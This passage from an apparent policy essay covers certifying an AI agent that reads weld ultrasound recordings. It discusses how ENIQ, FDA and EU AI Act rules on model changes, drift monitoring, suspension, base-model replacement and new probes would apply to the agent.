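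ENIQ's procedure certificates last until the procedure, the equipment or a mandatory code changes. They are a better model for an agent than the inspectors' five-year certificates. The certifier should still add an expiry date, perhaps after two years, in case someone has made a change without reporting it. By then, other users of the same base model may also have found weaknesses that the original examination did not test for.

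### Matching the test to the change

Under ENIQ's method, a plant can make a purely editorial change to a procedure without consulting the qualification body if it can trace the new text back to the certified revision. The plant must send any technical change to the body, which either extends the certificate or asks for more checks first.

Rewording a sentence in a written procedure will not normally change what a human inspector does, but it may change a language model's answer. Any edit to text that the model reads should therefore count as a technical change rather than an editorial one, even if it only corrects a spelling mistake.

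The table sorts changes to the weld-reading agent by how much of the earlier evidence they put in doubt.

| What changes | Notice to the certifier | Partial test | Full re-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The same files on new computers, with identical answers | Retraining under a plan that the certifier has approved | Any other retraining, or a new base model |
| Instructions | Text that only people read | The wording or layout of referral notes | Rules for accepting, rejecting or referring welds |
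| Tools | A security update that leaves every answer unchanged | A new file converter | A tool that gives the agent new information or powers |
| Data source | A replacement probe of the same model | A different model of probe | A different inspection method or type of steel |
| Human partner | A new inspector with the required certificate | A new screen layout, or a higher cap on referrals | An end to human review of some decisions |

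The developer can propose a class for a change, but the certifier should decide, because the developer saves money if the change needs only a notice. To check whether a change alters the agent's answers, the certifier can run both versions on 500 reference recordings. If no answer differs, the certifier can say with 95% confidence that the versions would disagree on fewer than 0.6% of similar recordings. If the agent generates its answers partly at random, both runs need the same random settings, or harmless variation will look like an effect of the change.

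### Letting a second version learn

Under ENIQ's two-version scheme, the frozen version, M1, keeps inspecting while the second, M2, learns from the new data. The plant cannot use M2's results until M2 qualifies. The developer would have to freeze M2 before the test, and another copy could then start learning.

ENIQ does not specify where M2's correct answers should come from. For most welds, the only answer on record would be M1's decision to accept. If M2 learned from those decisions, it would learn to miss the same defects as M1. It should be trained only on welds that an inspector has read or a laboratory has cut open. Seeded recordings must stay out of its training data because M2 would otherwise learn the answers to a test.

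The ban on using M2's results also needs an exception. If M2 reports a crack in a weld that M1 has accepted, the plant can't reasonably ignore that report. The exception could let M2's results prompt an extra human check, but never remove one.

The American standards body ASTM is just as wary of systems that keep learning. Its *Standard Guide for the Qualification and Control of the Assisted Defect Recognition* (E3327, 2021) covers only deterministic systems whose code and parameters stay fixed after qualification. It allows deep learning if training has finished by then. The guide is of limited use for the weld-reading agent because it deals with X-ray images and software that helps a person decide. It would also exclude an agent whose answers are partly random, even if the agent's version were frozen.

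### Changes approved in advance

Full re-examination for every update would discourage developers from making improvements. The US FDA addresses this by letting medical device manufacturers seek approval for planned changes together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance, asks the manufacturer to describe each change, explain how it will develop, test and introduce it, and assess the benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

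Under the FDA's 2024 edition, such a plan can cover, for example, retraining a model on more data of the same kind or accepting images from another make of scanner. The intended use has to stay the same, and the FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. It will also consider automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals. If a retrained model fails the agreed tests and the manufacturer releases it anyway, the FDA can go to court to stop sales or seize the product.

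Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has been through an update of this kind. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original's sensitivity and specificity targets. Its developers tested it on a locked set of cases from patients who were not in the training data, and checked that it did no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

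A certifier of weld-reading agents should compare each update with both the previous version and the original targets. If each update only had to come within half a percentage point of the one before, six updates could lower the detection rate by three points without failing a test. A version that only had to meet the original targets could lose much of its predecessor's skill on one type of flaw and still pass on average.

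Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 (5.4%) had one. The study's researchers call this a missed opportunity and suspect there are barriers that nobody has identified. One may be that manufacturers have to foresee the change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on EU law, notes that this is often impossible for innovative devices.

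The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider defined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation are exempt, so the Act allows something close to the FDA's plans. But the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out. The postponed high-risk requirements do not apply yet, so nobody has tested this in practice.

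Uncertainty and cost currently discourage European medical device manufacturers from updating their models. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that they often sell a static model because an update may trigger a new assessment. This keeps the certificate valid, but known faults remain and the model isn't adjusted as the data drift.

The FDA's guidance is the better pattern for a weld-reading agent because it requires the developer to set the tests before seeing the results. An approved plan might let the developer retrain the agent twice a year on new recordings from the same probe, with a locked test each time. Separate updates for each plant would be a mistake, because the plants would soon be running different agents and the certifier could no longer pool their results.

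### Watching for drift

Regulators mostly learn about failures from incident reports, which are a poor way to detect slow decline. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture gradual degradation because such degradation is not a reportable event. In weld inspection, a missed crack may also stay hidden for years. Plants should therefore have to report every flaw later found in a weld the agent accepted, even if it caused no harm, and send the certifier the original recording. ENIQ expects the qualification file to be updated when plant experience differs from the qualification evidence.

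A rising false call rate, which ENIQ suggests watching, can give an earlier warning. Suppose an agent normally rejects 1% of sound welds, and an inspector reviews every rejection. A plant that sends the agent 1,000 sound welds a month should see about ten false rejections a month, with a standard deviation of about three. The plant might therefore raise an alarm at 20, which chance alone would trigger about once in 25 years.

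That alarm would be slow to detect a small change. If the false rejection rate rose to 1.5%, the plant would reach 20 false rejections in only about one month in eight. Ten plants together would average 100 a month at the normal rate and 150 at the higher one, so an alarm set at 130 would detect the rise within a month about 95% of the time. Pooled figures are best for detecting a problem that affects every plant, such as a faulty software update, but separate figures are better for detecting a worn probe, because its effect would disappear in the total. With a separate alarm at each of 100 plants, there would be a false alarm about every three months, so an alarm should lead to an investigation, not an automatic suspension.

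Two routine checks would help find the cause. The plant can run a fixed set of recordings through the agent every month. If the answers change, something in the software has changed. A technician can also scan a steel block with known flaws and compare the echoes with last month's. If the agent gives the same answers to the old recordings but the block's echoes are weaker, the probe is the likely cause.

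Setting the threshold for action is harder. *Developing and Qualifying an ML Application for MRO Assistance* (Ebel, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) describes software, developed with Siemens Energy, that finds damage on gas turbine blades. The team set a minimum of 80% for its performance, and experts labelled more training images whenever it fell below that. The figure was provisional because the team had no experience to base it on. In earlier tests, the software's accuracy was only 54.2% for surface cracks. More training is a reasonable response when an engineer makes every final decision, as at Siemens Energy. If an agent accepts welds without an engineer's review, a result below the threshold has to reduce its authority before any retraining begins.

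Seeded recordings offer a firmer basis for a threshold. Suppose the certifier sends the agent 600 seeded flaws a year. Even an excellent agent, which accepts one flawed weld in 1,000, would accept at least one of them in 45% of years. A single error is enough reason to return the agent to closer supervision, but not to suspend it everywhere. Four or more errors in a year justify suspending it everywhere, because the excellent agent would make that many in only about one year in 300, while an agent that accepts 1% of flawed welds would do so in 85% of years.

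Some events justify suspension even if they happen only once, for example when the agent's files do not match the certified version, the developer has concealed a fault, or a pipe bursts at a weld whose flaw was plain in the recording.

### When every copy stops

A suspended agent may not accept welds until the certifier knows what went wrong. Withdrawal permanently ends the certificate for that version. Unlike the loss of one inspector's certificate, which leaves a single vacancy, a suspension stops the agent from accepting welds on the same day at every plant that uses it.

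Suppose plants give the agent 100,000 welds a year. Inspectors already read about 18,000 of them: the referrals, the rejections and a 10% sample of the accepted welds. If the agent stops, inspectors have to read the other 82,000 too. At 20 minutes each, that is about 27,000 hours, or a year's work for 16 or 17 more inspectors. Re-reading the welds that the agent accepted without review in the previous year would take about another 27,000 hours. The plants should start with the pipes where a failure would do the most harm and the welds most like the one that exposed the fault.

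The extra inspectors must hold valid certificates, and an inspector who has read no welds for over a year may have lost theirs. Sharing the 18,000 routine readings among 20 inspectors could prevent this. Each would get about 37 days of work a year, more than enough to keep a certificate in date. Giving all the work to four full-time specialists would be more convenient for the plants, but the other 16 inspectors would then be out of practice when the agent failed.

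The certifier can also limit the disruption by suspending only part of the certificate's scope. If the agent has missed flaws only in pipe walls thicker than 20 mm, it could keep reading thinner pipe while the certifier checks whether the fault extends further. On the thicker pipe, it could still mark suspicious areas, provided that an inspector reads the whole recording.

A plant can also lose a certified agent that has no fault, because suppliers of rented models retire old versions. The certificate is still valid, but the plant can no longer run the agent it covers. A replacement needs an examination and at least six months of supervised cases, so the contract should guarantee at least a year's notice before a version is retired. If the supplier won't promise this, the developer should use a model whose files it can keep.

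Someone should keep a working copy of each old version of the agent. If a weld accepted in 2027 fails in 2036, investigators will want to run the version that accepted it on the original recording, to find out whether the agent missed the crack or the recording never showed it. They may then have to trace other welds with the same problem.

### A new base model

If the developer moves the weld-reading agent to a newer language model, the agent needs a full re-examination, because the model makes the judgements that the examination tested. This applies even if the instructions, tools and probe stay the same and the new version does better on the developer's own recordings. An approved change plan would not remove the requirement. Even under the FDA's rules, such a plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement", according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor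 technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

A new version of an agent can make fewer errors overall and still miss flaws that the old version caught. Suppose both versions read the same 600 flawed welds, and the old one accepts six while the new one accepts three. If all nine errors are on different welds, the new version has missed three flaws that the old one found. The improvement may also be luck, since nine tosses of a fair coin split six to three or more unevenly about half the time. If the three new misses are all incomplete penetration, the certifier should test more flaws of that type before it lets the new version accept such welds.

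Re-testing a newer model requires new recordings, because the model may have trained on material that did not exist when its predecessor was built, including recordings from the earlier examination if they leaked. Frequent upgrades, like retakes, also give weak versions more chances to pass by luck.

While the new version is under test, the old one can keep working. The new version reads the same welds, and an inspector settles any disagreement. If the two versions disagree on 2% of 50,000 welds in six months, the inspector has 1,000 welds to read, which takes about 330 hours. The test also needs seeded flaws and a random sample of the welds that both versions accept, because both may miss the same kinds of flaw.

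The certifier can reuse some earlier evidence. ENIQ allows assessors to rely on previous results for a machine-learning system that has worked in similar settings, if they can show that its input data has not changed. Here the system is new but the data is the same, so the certifier can keep what it knows about the plants' probes and records, and might reduce the supervised real welds from 10,000 to 4,000. It should repeat the tests on all 300 seeded flaws, since those test the new model's judgement.

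### A new ultrasonic probe

Suppose the agent stays the same but one plant buys a different model of probe. A human inspector would check its calibration, practise with it and carry on under the same certificate. But the agent's certificate names one probe, because an agent trained on one probe's recordings may misread another's. For example, the new probe might produce a wider beam, making a short crack look longer and fainter.

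This change needs only a partial re-test. The certifier can skip the theory questions and the cases where a manager presses the agent to accept a weld, since the new probe should not affect them. But it needs to repeat the tests of sound welds, flaws and ambiguous echoes. An approved change plan could cover this kind of test, much as the FDA allows for new models of imaging equipment.

The certifier can reuse the steel specimens from the original examination, because the frozen agent retains nothing from it. Reusing them would be unsafe with a new base model. If each specimen holds four flaws, the 474 flaws fill about 120 specimens. At an hour per scan, a technician needs about 120 hours for these and another 200 for the sound welds. This is far cheaper than making new flaws, and it lets the certifier apply the original pass marks in full. If the agent fails with the new probe, its certificate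 for the old probe is still valid, and other plants can keep using the agent with that probe.

The agent must refer any weld that has changed since its last inspection. With a new probe, almost every echo may look different from the earlier scan, and the resulting referrals could overwhelm the inspectors. Telling the agent to ignore differences between probes would reduce referrals, but it might then also ignore a growing crack.

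A technician should instead scan a few dozen welds with both probes, so that the developer can work out a correction and build it into the file converter. The certifier then has to test the correction as well. It can give the agent a series of scans of a slowly growing crack, the earlier ones from the old probe and the latest from the new one, and check that the agent still refers the weld.
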